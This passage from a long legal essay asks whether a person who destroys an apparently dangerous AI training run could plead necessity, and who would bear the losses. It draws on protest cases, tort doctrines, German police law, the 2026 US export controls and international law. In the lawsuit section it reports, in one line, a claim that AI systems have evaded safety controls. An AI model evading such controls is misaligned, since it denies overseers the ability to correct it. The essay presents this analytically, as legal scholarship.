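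They relied on the Criminal Damage Act's rule on protecting other property, under which honest beliefs are enough. The Court of Appeal agreed with the trial judge's decision to keep the defence from the jury. It took Valerie Hill's beliefs as she described them, but held that cutting the fence was too remote from protecting her home to count in law as an act done to protect it. It also found no evidence that she thought her home needed immediate protection, as the rule requires. The court therefore did not need to decide whether a Soviet attack was likely.

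An act can be only remotely connected to preventing a catastrophe and still have a large expected benefit. Suppose Hill's plan would work only if other people joined in, the Americans lost confidence in the base, they left, and the Soviet Union then stopped targeting the area. If each of these four steps had an even chance of happening once the previous one had, the plan had about a 6% chance of success. Someone who thought a nuclear strike was likely might reasonably consider that worth damaging a fence. But the same reasoning could justify almost any protest if the protesters feared a large enough catastrophe, which may be a good reason for courts to require a more direct connection. The engineer's shutdown would have met that requirement, because it stopped the run she feared without anyone else having to change their mind.

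Climate activists tried in England have sometimes been able to put such a defence to a jury. In 2008 a jury in Maidstone acquitted six Greenpeace activists over damage to the chimney at Kingsnorth, a coal-fired power station they had tried to shut down. They argued that they were protecting property around the world from climate change, and the climate scientist James Hansen testified for them. The jury had to consider what the activists believed and why they acted, but it did not have to decide whether briefly closing one power station would save any particular building.

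Later defendants relied on a different part of the Act, which protects people who honestly believe that the owner would have consented to the damage if the owner had known about it and its circumstances. They said the owners would have consented if they had understood how serious climate change was. In 2024 the Court of Appeal held that the "circumstances" of the damage do not include the merits or urgency of a protester's cause. The ruling kept much of the evidence about climate change out of court because it was no longer relevant to the defence.

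Ruling out a defence before trial can affect a defendant's choices, as a recent case shows. In October 2023 two supporters of the campaign group Just Stop Oil sprayed orange paint on the Radcliffe Camera, a historic library building in Oxford. According to Just Stop Oil (2026), the judge ruled out defences based on belief in consent and on proportionality before the trial, suggested that he could suspend their sentences if they pleaded guilty, and warned that they might otherwise go to prison. Both received suspended sentences in September 2026.

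In 2021 a London jury acquitted six Extinction Rebellion protesters who had damaged Shell's headquarters, even though the judge had told the jurors that moral justification was not a lawful excuse. Extinction Rebellion UK's *Jury declares protestors not guilty of conspiracy in “Victory for common sense”* (2026) reports another acquittal, of five people accused of conspiring to smash the windows of Rupert Murdoch's newspaper headquarters. Such verdicts do not establish that a danger was real or that the law recognises a defence, because jurors may acquit out of sympathy for the defendants or because the prosecution has failed to prove another part of its case.

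American federal courts are strict about protests of this kind. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), the defendants had disrupted a tax office in Arizona to protest against American involvement in El Salvador. The Ninth Circuit held that necessity is never a defence to "indirect civil disobedience", which means breaking a law other than the one being protested against. It reasoned partly that such protests are unlikely to prevent the harm and that people can always petition Congress instead. Under this rule, the defence fails however well founded the protesters' fears are. Kaufmyn was tried in a state court, which did not have to follow *Schoon*, but her blockade was the kind of protest the decision describes.

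Some state courts have been more willing to let juries consider a necessity defence. In 2016 the climate activist Ken Ward closed a valve on an oil pipeline in Washington state. The trial judge barred him from arguing necessity, and a jury convicted him of burglary. In 2019 the state's Court of Appeals reversed the conviction because he had offered enough evidence for a jury to consider the defence. Ward had spent decades campaigning by lawful means, and he argued that these had failed and that direct action could work. His act resembles the engineer's more closely than Kaufmyn's does, because he interrupted the activity he thought was dangerous.

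In Minnesota, an appeal court let another group of pipeline protesters prepare a necessity defence. At their trial in 2018, the judge acquitted them at the end of the prosecution's case because prosecutors had not proved that they damaged the pipeline, so the jury never heard their defence. In Boston that year, a judge accepted a necessity defence from thirteen people who had protested against a gas pipeline. Prosecutors had by then reduced the charges to civil infractions, so the defendants no longer faced a criminal conviction.

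Climate defendants could usually show that there was a danger more easily than AI defendants. Scientists broadly agree that burning fossil fuels warms the planet, so the parties mainly disputed whether the protest would help and what else the protesters could have done. AI experts disagree much more about the chance of a catastrophe. If a court accepted that an act like the engineer's was urgent, effective and the only option, it would then have to judge that chance, and the climate cases offer little guidance on doing so.

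### Extinction in the civil courts

Russell was also a witness in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which Musk had co-founded. Musk claimed that the company had betrayed its founding mission by adding a for-profit arm. OpenAI asked the court to exclude Russell's testimony and called him a "prominent AI doomer", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*. On 30 April 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that Russell could not discuss extinction or catastrophe, as NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reported.

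The judge allowed some testimony about danger. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* describes Russell telling the jury about cybersecurity threats and misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers did not intend. SecurityWeek reported that he also warned that the first company to develop artificial general intelligence would gain a very large advantage. According to PBS, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case.

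The chance of extinction had little bearing on Musk's claim, because OpenAI could have kept or broken its promises whether or not AI was deadly. Excluding the testimony therefore did not imply that extinction was impossible. In a necessity trial, by contrast, the danger is part of the defence, so a court that excluded all evidence of it would prevent the defendant from showing that her belief was reasonable.

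In a lawsuit filed in San Francisco on 12 November 2026, four nonprofits are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business (Nagle, 2026, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*). They want the court to freeze frontier AI development because of the risk of cyberattacks and catastrophe. The danger itself is at issue, and nobody has to justify property damage such as a broken lock or a ruined cluster. The court also cannot fault the plaintiffs for failing to use legal means, since they are doing so by suing.

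Kaufmyn could argue that she should go free because she reasonably believed in a danger, even if she was wrong. The plaintiffs' sincerity will not help them much, because someone who asks a court to stop a company's work normally has to show that harm is likely enough to justify the order. The companies may have to disclose private test results, and the court can consider evidence that no protester has seen. This brings the case closer to the best-evidence reading of danger, discussed earlier with the engineer, than to a judgement of what one person had reason to believe.

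The court may still avoid deciding how dangerous AI is. It could find that the nonprofits have no right to sue over a harm that threatens everyone, or that legislators should decide how to regulate AI. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported lawyers' doubts about such suits in September, two months before this one. In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, Hetzscholdt (2026) thinks the complaint contains credible evidence that AI systems have evaded safety controls, but considers its claims about existential threats speculative.

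The suit could affect later necessity defences whatever its outcome. If the court hears the case in full, prosecutors can argue that a later protester had a legal alternative. If the court decides that nobody can sue before a catastrophe happens, the protester can reply that the courts had already turned away people like her, but she would still have to explain why she could not go to legislators or regulators.

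### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Altman's home in San Francisco was attacked in April 2026. Prosecutors charged a man named Moreno-Gama, who has pleaded not guilty. His lawyers say he was having a mental health crisis.

Fortune (2026) reported that Pause AI and Stop AI, two groups campaigning against AI development, faced questions after the attack. One interviewee warned that people can easily conflate the different groups trying to draw attention to AI's dangers. Sitting in front of a chained door is very different from attacking someone's home, even if the people who do these things have similar fears about AI.

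Suppose someone attacks an AI executive at home because she sincerely believes that his company has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Even if her estimate were correct, the attack would be unjustified, because she would have no good reason to think that injuring him would reduce the risk. The company would still have its staff, computers and models, and its competitors would carry on. If she thinks that a 10% risk entitles her to attack him anyway, she is mistaken about what morality and the law allow, and holding that mistaken belief sincerely is not a defence.

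She might also be convinced that the attack would end the company's work, but on the evidence-relative standard she would need good grounds for this belief too, and for thinking that nothing less harmful would work. The executive's public warnings about AI would not give her those grounds, for the same reasons that such warnings were poor evidence of a threat from the developer. His family, neighbours and staff would be bystanders, like the engineer's technician. If she tried to kill him, she could not plead duress of circumstances in English law, because that defence does not cover murder or attempted murder.

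A mental health crisis could reduce an attacker's blame or sentence if it seriously impaired her understanding or self-control. In extreme cases it might support a defence of insanity, but it would not make the attack permissible.

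## Who pays when a private person was wrong

If a jury acquits the engineer, the people she harmed can still sue her for their losses. A civil court might decide that she was entitled to act but still make her pay, as courts have done with people who damaged a stranger's property in a real emergency.

### The ship and the cabin

On 27 November 1905 the steamship *Reynolds* finished unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, during a storm too violent for it to leave. The crew kept it tied up, replacing each rope that wore through or broke, and the waves repeatedly threw it against the dock, doing $500 of damage. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co.* (1910), the Supreme Court of Minnesota held that the crew had acted prudently but that the shipowner had to pay for the damage, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship in a way that damaged the dock. If the storm had thrown a disabled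 ship against the dock, the shipowner would have owed nothing.

Two judges dissented. They thought someone who builds a dock and contracts with ships to use it accepts the risk of storms. They also found it odd that, on the majority's reasoning, the shipowner would have escaped liability if the crew had used the stronger ropes from the start.

Feinberg (1977), in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, describes a backpacker who breaks into a locked cabin to survive a blizzard, eats the food and burns the furniture. Feinberg thinks the backpacker is justified but owes the owner compensation, for the same reason that people must repay debts. In the terms he borrows from Thomson, the backpacker infringed the owner's right but did not violate it, because violating a right means infringing it wrongly. If the owner had no right in those circumstances, he might deserve sympathy,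 but nobody would owe him compensation.

This argument shows that somebody owes the cabin's owner money, but not that it must be the person who broke in. The backpacker both made the choice and benefited from it, so we don't have to ask which of the two made him responsible. The engineer, however, made the choice mainly to benefit other people.

### The house in San Francisco

During a fire in San Francisco on 24 December 1849, the city's chief magistrate, John Geary, had a house and store blown up to stop the flames from spreading. The owners were still carrying out their goods. They sued him for $65,000, and the trial court awarded them $7,500. In *Surocco v. Geary* (1853), the Supreme Court of California reversed the award. It held that someone who destroys a building in good faith and "under apparent necessity" to save the buildings around it is not personally liable. The court also denied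 the owners the value of the goods they might have saved, reasoning that blowing up a house would often be useless if people had to empty it first.

Geary was an official, but the court traced the right to destroy property in a fire to natural rights that exist independently of government. The word "apparent" also helps the engineer because it suggests that a reasonable mistake is enough. But the owners would have lost the house anyway, since the fire reached its site within minutes, whereas the cluster was not about to burn.

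According to the California Supreme Court's *Dunbar v. Alcalde of San Francisco*, Geary had blown up another house during the same fire, and referees found that it would not inevitably have burned. The court still held that the city owed the owner nothing, as it recalled a year later in *Correas v. City of San Francisco*. Because the owner had sued the city, the case did not settle whether Geary himself would have had to pay.

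### Public and private dangers

The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American judge-made law, keeps both results and makes the duty to pay depend on who was in danger. Cohan (2007), in *Private and Public Necessity and the Violation of Property Rights*, discusses its four main rules:

| | Entering land | Damaging goods | Who normally bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Danger to the public** | Section 196 | Section 262 | The owner |
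| **Danger to particular people or their property** | Section 197 | Section 263 | The person who did the damage |

Under all four rules, a reasonable belief in the danger is enough, even if it is false. Private individuals, like officials, can rely on the public rules, but only to avert an imminent disaster. Once the authorities have taken control, it is normally unreasonable for a private person to intervene, unless the responsible official unreasonably refuses to act.

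Cohan describes a case in which employees at a grain terminal ignored this limit. They feared an explosion at the dock, so they cast a burning ship adrift against the fire chief's orders, when firefighters had almost put the fire out. The move delayed the firefighters by several hours, the engine room exploded, and one person died. The court decided that the original danger had not been imminent enough to justify casting off the ship, and made the terminal pay punitive damages as well as compensation. An engineer who shut down a run after a regulator had examined it and told her to leave it alone could expect similar treatment.

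The engineer in the original story had no time to reach an official. If her belief was reasonable and a court accepted that the disaster was imminent, she would apparently owe the developer nothing for the cluster. Yet a captain who wrongly but reasonably thought a storm was about to wreck his ship would have to pay for any damage he did to a dock. Neither would have averted any harm.

One reason to treat the shipowner and the engineer differently is that the shipowner stood to gain from the captain's decision. A shipowner who keeps the ship and pays for the dock has a financial reason to damage the dock only when the ship is worth the cost. The engineer would pay the whole cost of the shutdown but receive only a tiny part of the expected benefit. It also seems unfair to profit from someone else's loss, but the engineer sought no profit.

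These are reasons for her to owe less than the shipowner, but not for the developer to receive less than the dock's owner. Her intention to save everyone doesn't reduce the developer's loss. A comment on section 196 concedes that the moral obligation to compensate people whose property is destroyed for the public good is "obviously very great".

English judges have suggested a different line, between saving property and saving lives. In *Esso Petroleum v. Southport Corporation*, the master of a tanker in trouble released more than 400 tons of oil, which fouled several miles of shore. The tanker's owners did not have to pay, since nobody had proved negligence. The trial judge doubted that a man could damage a stranger's property to save his own without paying, but thought that saving lives was different. On his approach, the backpacker would owe nothing for the furniture, even though only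 his own life was in danger.

### Shooting the wrong person

Someone who makes a mistake about property usually has to pay for it. A person who builds on a neighbour's land is trespassing even if he didn't know it was the neighbour's, as The ALI Adviser's *Trespass to Land and Intent Required for Trespass to Land* explains. American law is more lenient towards people who make mistakes in self-defence.

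In *Courvoisier v. Raymond* (1896), Courvoisier, a Colorado jeweller, drove intruders out of his building at night. A crowd threw stones at him, and he fired to frighten them off. Raymond, a police officer, came towards him from the direction of the crowd, and Courvoisier shot him. Courvoisier testified that his eyesight was poor and that he had taken Raymond for one of the rioters. The trial judge told the jurors to find for Raymond if he had not been assaulting Courvoisier. The Supreme Court of Colorado reversed the judgment because Courvoisier would owe nothing if he had honestly and reasonably feared for his life.

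It is strange that the backpacker has to pay for a stranger's cabin window even though he really needed shelter, while a man who reasonably mistakes an innocent police officer for an attacker can shoot him without paying his medical bills. The usual explanation for denying an attacker compensation is that he brought the harm on himself, but that doesn't apply to an innocent officer like Raymond.

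The House of Lords considered a mistaken shooting in *Ashley v Chief Constable of Sussex Police* (2008). During an armed raid before dawn in 1998, a police officer entered a dark bedroom and within seconds shot James Ashley, who was naked and unarmed. A criminal court acquitted the officer of murder and manslaughter. The chief constable admitted that the police had planned the raid negligently but denied that the shooting was a battery, arguing that the officer had acted in self-defence. Ashley's family wanted a civil court to decide whether it was a battery, although winning would bring them no more money.

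The Lords let the claim go ahead. They held that an honest but unreasonable belief, which can be enough for an acquittal, is not enough in a civil case. Lord Bingham explained that criminal and civil trials serve different purposes. The burden of proof also differs, because a civil defendant must prove self-defence, according to the Judicial Communications Office's *Ashley & Ashley v The Chief Constable of Sussex Police* (2006).

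The Lords left open whether even a reasonable mistake is a defence to a civil claim. The New Law Journal's *Trespass to the person* (2008) reports that it "may be that even that will not suffice". A court that required a real attack for self-defence could treat the officer as blameless and still compensate the dead man's family. The court in *Vincent* did much the same when it compensated the dock's owner despite treating the crew as prudent.

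### The German Civil Code

German civil law treats damage to a dangerous object differently from damage to anything else. Under section 228 of the Civil Code, a person may destroy the thing that creates a danger if this is necessary and not out of proportion to the danger, and owes compensation only if the danger was her own fault. Section 904 covers property that didn't create the danger. The owner has to tolerate the damage if it averts a present and much greater harm, but can demand compensation. The section doesn't specify who must pay. The Federal Court of Justice has held that the person who did the damage must, though many scholars would charge whoever benefited.

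If the run had really been dangerous, the engineer could have destroyed the cluster without paying for it, but would have owed compensation for any unconnected property she damaged. Because the run was harmless, neither section covers her if the court requires a real danger. Section 823, the general rule on wrongful damage, would then apply, and it requires intention or negligence. If she was careful but mistaken, she might owe nothing. She could therefore owe the customers more for averting a real disaster than for acting on a false alarm, which would be perverse.

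Section 231 offers a way to avoid this result. It concerns self-help, which means enforcing a legal claim without waiting for the authorities. Suppose a creditor seizes a traveller's suitcase at an airport because he thinks the traveller is a debtor fleeing the country. If he has the wrong person, he must pay for any damage even if his mistake wasn't negligent, because he acted in place of the authorities and so bears the risk of being wrong. The section doesn't mention necessity, but a court could reason that the engineer also acted in place of the authorities and should bear the same risk.

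American law has a similar rule for people who use force to take back their own goods. A reasonable mistake does not protect them unless the other person induced it, according to a comment in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Second, Torts, § 100*.

### Who ought to pay

The case for making the engineer pay is that she alone decided to impose the loss, acting on her own estimate of the risk, so other people should not bear all of it. This is convincing if she was careless. But if she was careful and her evidence required her to act, she would lose everything for doing what she ought to have done, while a colleague who saw the same evidence and did nothing would keep his savings. An objectivist would reply that she ought not to have acted, but even an objectivist may hesitate to ruin someone for a blameless mistake.

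The developer might have to bear its own loss if its conduct led to the mistake. Section 197 denies compensation to landowners whose wrongful or careless conduct caused the threat. Cohan explains that, under this rule, a farmer would owe nothing for damage he did while retrieving cattle that had strayed through a neighbour's defective fence. If the developer knew that one of its safety exercises produced alarming logs but didn't label them, a court could reasonably reduce its claim. A 30% reduction, for example, would cut the claim from $2 billion to $1.4 billion. The developer's general warnings about AI should not count against it here either, and its carelessness could not reduce what anyone owed the customers or the technician.

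Since the engineer acted for the public, the public might pay. Shared among 340 million Americans, a loss of $2.3 billion comes to about $7 each. Geary's lawyers similarly argued in *Surocco* that if anyone owed the owners money, it was the people whose property the demolition had saved. They compared the case with general average, the maritime rule that when a captain throws some of the cargo overboard to save the ship, everyone whose property survives shares the loss.

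The engineer saved nobody's property, which weakens this comparison. In 1922 an English court ruled on a captain who wrongly thought his ship was on fire and damaged the cargo by sending steam into the hold. The court held that the loss was not general average, because there had been no real peril. If danger means a chance of harm, a harmless outcome would not prove there was no danger, and the engineer might still have removed a real risk. But the public never asked her to spend $2.3 billion on removing it. A fund that paid for every sincere false alarm would also let private individuals spend public money on their own judgement. The fund could limit this by paying only when a court had found the belief reasonable and there had been no time to reach the authorities.

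Another option is to leave the loss with the victims, as if a storm had destroyed the cluster. The developer and the customers know that data centres sometimes fail, and they could have bought insurance. The dissenting judges in *Vincent* reasoned in roughly this way about the dock. But unlike a storm, the engineer deliberately imposed the loss on a few people for the sake of everyone, and she picked them only because they were using the machines she could reach. The insurance argument is weakest for the technician, because money can't fully make up for an injury.

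If the mistake was reasonable, it seems fairest for the public to pay, because otherwise a few people bear the cost of protecting everyone. If it was unreasonable, the engineer should pay what she can. In either case, the victims will be compensated only if somebody has set up a fund or can afford to pay.

### What $200,000 can do

Suppose the engineer owns $200,000, a court holds her liable for everything, and the technician's injury is worth $1 million. If the claimants share her money in proportion to their losses, as ordinary creditors do in a bankruptcy, they get:

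| | Loss | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | $2 billion | about $173,800 |
| **Customers** | $300 million | about $26,100 |
| **Technician** | $1 million | about $87 |

Paying the technician first would be much fairer. He would recover a fifth of his loss, and the developer would give up an amount equal to less than 0.01% of its loss. But ordinary bankruptcy rules don't rank creditors by how badly they need the money.

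Whether her act was justified could matter more in a later bankruptcy than in the lawsuit itself. In the United States, bankruptcy normally frees a person from debts she cannot pay, but not from debts for "willful and malicious injury". She meant to destroy the cluster, so her act was willful. Courts commonly call an injury malicious only if the person had no just cause or excuse, so a bankruptcy court might have to decide whether her belief in the emergency gave her one. If the court decided that it didn't, the developer could pursue her earnings for many years.

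The claimants would therefore look for someone richer, starting with the engineer's employer, which operated the data centre. Employers generally have to pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. In *Ashley*, the family's claim against the chief constable rested on this principle, so it could succeed only if an individual officer had committed a wrong. Likewise, if public necessity protected the engineer, the claimants could not make her employer pay simply because it employed her.

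Even if the engineer had committed a wrong, her employer could argue that she was not doing her job when she shut down a customer's cluster to save humanity. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from the supermarket chain Morrisons, whose employee had published the payroll data of about 100,000 colleagues out of spite. The engineer's motive was better, but it had no more to do with her employer's business than his did.

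The developer could also argue that the employer was itself careless, for instance by letting one person shut down a cluster irreversibly. Contracts between data centres and their customers often cap such claims far below the actual loss. The technician may be in a better position. If he was working for the data-centre company at the time, workers' compensation would normally cover his medical treatment and part of his lost wages, and he would not have to prove that anyone was at fault.

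The engineer's liability insurance would probably not help much. Such policies usually exclude harm that the insured person expected or intended. Many make an exception for injuries caused by reasonable force to protect people or property, which might cover the technician's injuries. The exception often doesn't extend to property damage, and a typical limit of $1 million would pay for less than 0.05% of the loss anyway. The developer and the customers would do better to claim on their own insurance. Their insurers could then sue the engineer, but would have little reason to pursue a case that could recover only $200,000.

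So whether the law holds the engineer liable matters enormously to her but hardly at all to the developer and the customers.

### Restitution after a conviction

A criminal court can order an offender to compensate the victims as part of the sentence. American judges have ordered this for activists who said they were preventing a catastrophe. In 2021 a federal judge in Iowa sentenced Jessica Reznicek, who had damaged the Dakota Access oil pipeline, to eight years in prison and ordered her to pay about $3.2 million. Another federal judge ordered seven Catholic activists who had broken into a nuclear submarine base in Georgia to pay about $33,500 between them.

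A federal judge sentencing someone for a property crime normally has to order restitution for the full loss. The offender's means affect only how fast she must pay. If a federal court convicted the engineer and ordered her to pay $2.3 billion at $1,000 a month, she would need about 190,000 years to pay it off. Bankruptcy would not cancel the order.

If she were acquitted, she would not face such an order, but she could still be sued. In a civil case, she might have to prove her defence rather than just raise a reasonable doubt.

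### Whether liability would deter the right people

Under strict liability, the engineer would owe damages whenever the run turned out to be harmless, however careful she had been. Since she can't lose more than the $200,000 she owns, shutting down a run with an estimated 10% chance of being dangerous would cost her $180,000 on average.

Such a rule would give her a strong reason to check first. Suppose she ran the second test from the earlier example, which gives a false alarm for 5% of harmless runs, and shut down the cluster only if the test gave an alarm. Her chance of stopping a harmless run would fall from 90% to 4.5%, and her expected payment from $180,000 to $9,000. A rule that made her pay only for negligence would give her the same incentive only if she expected the court to find out that she had skipped the test.

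However, she could avoid paying anything by leaving the run alone. Suppose the catastrophe would cost $115 billion, spread equally over 100 million people including her. Her share would be $1,150, so at a 10% probability her expected loss would be $115. Even if a second alarm raised the probability to 67%, she would be risking about $66,000 to avoid an expected loss of about $770. If she cared only about her own money, she would never stop the run, even though a shutdown at a 10% probability would prevent $9.2 billion more in expected harm than it cost. Strict liability would therefore deter justified shutdowns as well as false alarms.

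Liability would do much less to deter someone who feared extinction. Many people would give up all their savings to escape a 10% chance of dying, and someone convinced by a rumour that disaster was certain would be even harder to deter. Once the engineer expected to lose everything, liability would also give her no reason to limit the damage, since she would pay the same $200,000 whether she destroyed $2 million worth of equipment or a $2 billion run.

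For these reasons, it seems better to hold her fully liable for a careless mistake but ask for at most a modest contribution if her mistake was reasonable. The employer is easier to influence, because it has more to lose and controls who can shut down a cluster. But if it had to pay for every false alarm, it might prevent any employee from stopping a run. That would protect harmless runs but leave nobody on site able to stop a dangerous one. The employer could instead require two people to agree to a shutdown and keep someone with the authority to pause a run on call at all hours.

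## When a government stops an AI project by mistake

Suppose a regulator had seen the engineer's evidence and ordered the shutdown itself. The run would have been just as harmless and the losses just as large, but the regulator would have had legal authority to act, and the state could afford to cover the losses. If the developer is in the same country as the regulator, courts can decide separately whether the officials acted lawfully and who bears the loss. If the developer is in another country, international law excuses mistakes less readily, but there may be no court to apply it.

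### Apparent danger in German police law

When German police act on a false alarm, courts judge the action by how things reasonably looked at the time, but they decide who pays by what is known afterwards. A false alarm is called an *Anscheinsgefahr*, or apparent danger, if a careful official would have concluded that there was a danger. Kirchhof (2011), in *Leitsätze und Schaubilder Nr. 3A*, explains that the action remains lawful because police can prevent harm only by acting before it happens. They therefore have to rely on a forecast, and it would be contradictory to condemn a sound forecast because of what people learned later. If the officials were careless, however, the danger was merely imagined and their action was unlawful.

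When officials know that they lack the facts to make a forecast, German law treats the situation as a suspected danger and normally permits them only to investigate. Kirchhof notes that the probability required for an actual danger falls as the threatened harm gets worse. For something as important as the groundwater supply, the mere possibility of harm is usually enough. A well-supported 10% chance of mass death would therefore probably count as a danger rather than a suspected one. A regulator with only one ambiguous log could order a pause and an inspection, but hardly an irreversible shutdown.

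A Bavarian case shows who may have to pay for damage when police act on a suspected danger. In 2020 police went to a reported fight, where someone identified a man as the attacker. He ran away, an officer caught him, and they both fell against a parked car. The state paid the car's owner €4,309.91 and then billed the man. The administrative court in Ansbach upheld the bill in *Regressanspruch bei Anscheinsgefahr oder Gefahrenverdacht* (2025), because by running away he had given the police reason to suspect a danger. The court asked whether, in hindsight, he was responsible for that appearance of danger, and he could be responsible without being at fault or having hit anyone.

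The owner of the Renault had a claim whether or not the police had acted lawfully, and she did not have to use her own insurance first. The court explained that the state pays so that bystanders don't bear the risk that the person responsible has no money. The engineer's victims bore that risk when they had to share her $200,000.

If a similar rule covered the regulator's shutdown, the state would compensate the customers and the technician. The developer's claim would depend on why its run looked dangerous. German civil courts generally compensate someone who only seemed to be the source of a danger, if he was not responsible for that appearance. If a rival had sent the regulator a forged test report, the developer could recover its $2 billion. If the developer had left alarming logs from a safety exercise unlabelled, it might recover nothing and have to reimburse the state for the customers'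 losses.

This seems a good way to divide the problem, because officials can act on their evidence without making bystanders pay for it. But even in hindsight, it may be unclear whether there was a danger. If the run had a real 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, the developer arguably did pose a danger, even though nothing would have happened. A $2 billion claim could then depend on whether the court judged danger by the chance of catastrophe or by what would have happened.

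### Oil terminals and burned timber in America

The US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use, but courts recognise an exception for emergencies. In December 1941, as Japanese troops approached Manila, the US Army blew up oil companies' terminals there so that the Japanese could not use them. The government paid for the oil it had used or destroyed but not for the terminals. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court held that the government owed nothing more, and compared the demolition to destroying a building in the path of a fire. Two justices dissented because they thought the public should pay for what the government destroys for the common good.

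*TrinCo v. United States* (2013) requires the government to show that there really was an emergency. While fighting wildfires in California in 2008, the Forest Service burned about 1,800 acres of a private company's timber, worth roughly $6.6 million, to deprive the fires of fuel. A trial court dismissed the company's claim, but the Federal Circuit revived it. The court held that to avoid paying, the government had to show an actual emergency, an imminent danger, and a response that was really necessary, not just that it had been fighting a fire.

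In both cases the danger was real, so neither court had to decide what happens after a reasonable false alarm. *Mitchell v. Harmony* (1851) concerned an army officer who had seized a trader's goods during the war with Mexico. The Supreme Court said that an officer is not a trespasser if he had reasonable grounds to believe there was an immediate peril, even if his information later proves false, and that the government must compensate the owner. Together these statements come close to the German rule, although *Caltex* later weakened the compensation requirement.

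The fairest reading of *TrinCo* would require payment when a regulator destroys a harmless cluster. Suppose the government stops ten runs, each with a 10% chance of catastrophe, at a cost of $2.3 billion per run. If it compensates the owners of the nine runs expected to be harmless, it pays $20.7 billion, or about $61 for each American. Compensation only moves the loss from owners to taxpayers, so a shutdown is still worthwhile if the catastrophe would cause more than $23 billion in damage. The engineer, unlike the government, could not spread the cost of her mistakes over many cases or many taxpayers. Officials also don't pay compensation themselves, so the prospect of it is less likely to deter them from a justified shutdown.

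### The June 2026 export controls

Governments can stop people from using an AI system without destroying anything. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an American official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the order.

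The alleged danger was misuse. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, says that Amazon had reportedly told the administration about a way to bypass safeguards and reach Mythos 5, and that the White House was worried about China's access to the model. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the national security concern, which it understood to be about Fable 5. It had reviewed a demonstration of the bypass, which found a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find.

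The government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to an Anthropic notice quoted by Willison (2026), and access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Lifting the controls doesn't show that the officials had been wrong. They may have concluded that the danger was never serious, or Anthropic may have convinced them that it had dealt with the danger. Anthropic's account of the demonstration supports the first explanation, but the company had an interest in minimising the problem, and the officials may have had evidence that it never saw.

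Anthropic and its customers bore the immediate loss of nearly three weeks' access. They would probably find it hard to get any compensation, even if the government was mistaken. When the government temporarily restricts the use of property without taking or destroying it, American courts usually weigh the economic harm against the purpose of the restriction, and owners seldom win. The government could also point out that its order covered only foreign nationals.

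The officials gave up a quick way to test their belief when they withheld the details from Anthropic, which could have told them which flaws were already public. Secrecy might be justified if the details would help attackers, but that is a weak reason to keep the details from the company that built the model.

### Necessity between states

If a state breaks an obligation to another state because of an emergency, it can plead necessity under Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. Its act must be the only way to protect an essential interest against "a grave and imminent peril", and must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state or of the international community. A state cannot use the plea if it contributed to the emergency, so a state that was racing to build the same kind of AI might fail for that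 reason alone.

The Commission's commentary sets a standard closest to the best-evidence reading of danger. It requires the peril to be objectively established and "not merely apprehended as possible". Although that wording sounds fact-relative, the commentary allows some uncertainty about the future if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. A state therefore does not have to prove that a catastrophe would have happened.

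The International Court of Justice applied strict conditions in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997). Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube. In 1989 Hungary suspended and later abandoned its part of the work because it feared for Budapest's drinking water and the river's ecology. The Court accepted that the environment was an essential interest, but held that Hungary was not the sole judge of the danger and that the feared damage was too uncertain. It also found that Hungary could have protected the riverbed and the water supply by other means, even if they were more expensive.

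The Court added that a distant peril can be imminent if its occurrence is already "certain and inevitable". A catastrophe with a 10% chance of occurring doesn't meet that test. A state could argue, like the engineer, that the risk itself was certain. But if experts' estimates of that risk differed by a factor of a hundred, a court would probably not find that the evidence clearly established the peril.

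Under Article 27, a state that successfully pleads necessity may still have to pay for the damage. Hungary conceded that it would owe its partner compensation even if its plea succeeded. The commentary leaves the states to negotiate the amount, so international law allows but does not guarantee a result like the one in *Vincent*, where a prudent shipowner had to pay for damage to the dock.

### Force used by mistake

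Shutting down a foreign data centre by force would raise a harder question than abandoning a dam. The UN Charter bans the use of force between states, but Article 51 makes an exception for self-defence "if an armed attack occurs".

In the 1980s, the US Navy attacked Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf after a missile hit a tanker and a mine damaged an American warship. The United States blamed Iran for both. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the International Court of Justice held that the United States had to prove Iran was responsible and had not done so. It also held that the requirement of necessity in self-defence is "strict and objective", leaving no "measure of discretion" to the state. Iran received no compensation, because it had sued under a commercial treaty and the Court found that the attacks had not breached the treaty's protection of trade between the two countries.

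The judgment doesn't directly say what happens if a state proves that its mistake was reasonable. Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer, took up that question in January 2020 after Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner that its forces had mistaken for an American cruise missile. Regojo Montero (2022), in *Mistakes of Fact in Use of Force Against Civilian Aircraft*, reports that Milanovic regards it as unsettled, and sets out his three arguments for holding the state responsible however reasonable its mistake:

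- Article 51 requires an armed attack, and an imagined attack is not one.
- The Articles on State Responsibility list six circumstances that stop an act from being wrongful, and mistake is not among them.
- A state that takes countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps in response to another state's breach, does so at its own risk if it has misjudged the situation.

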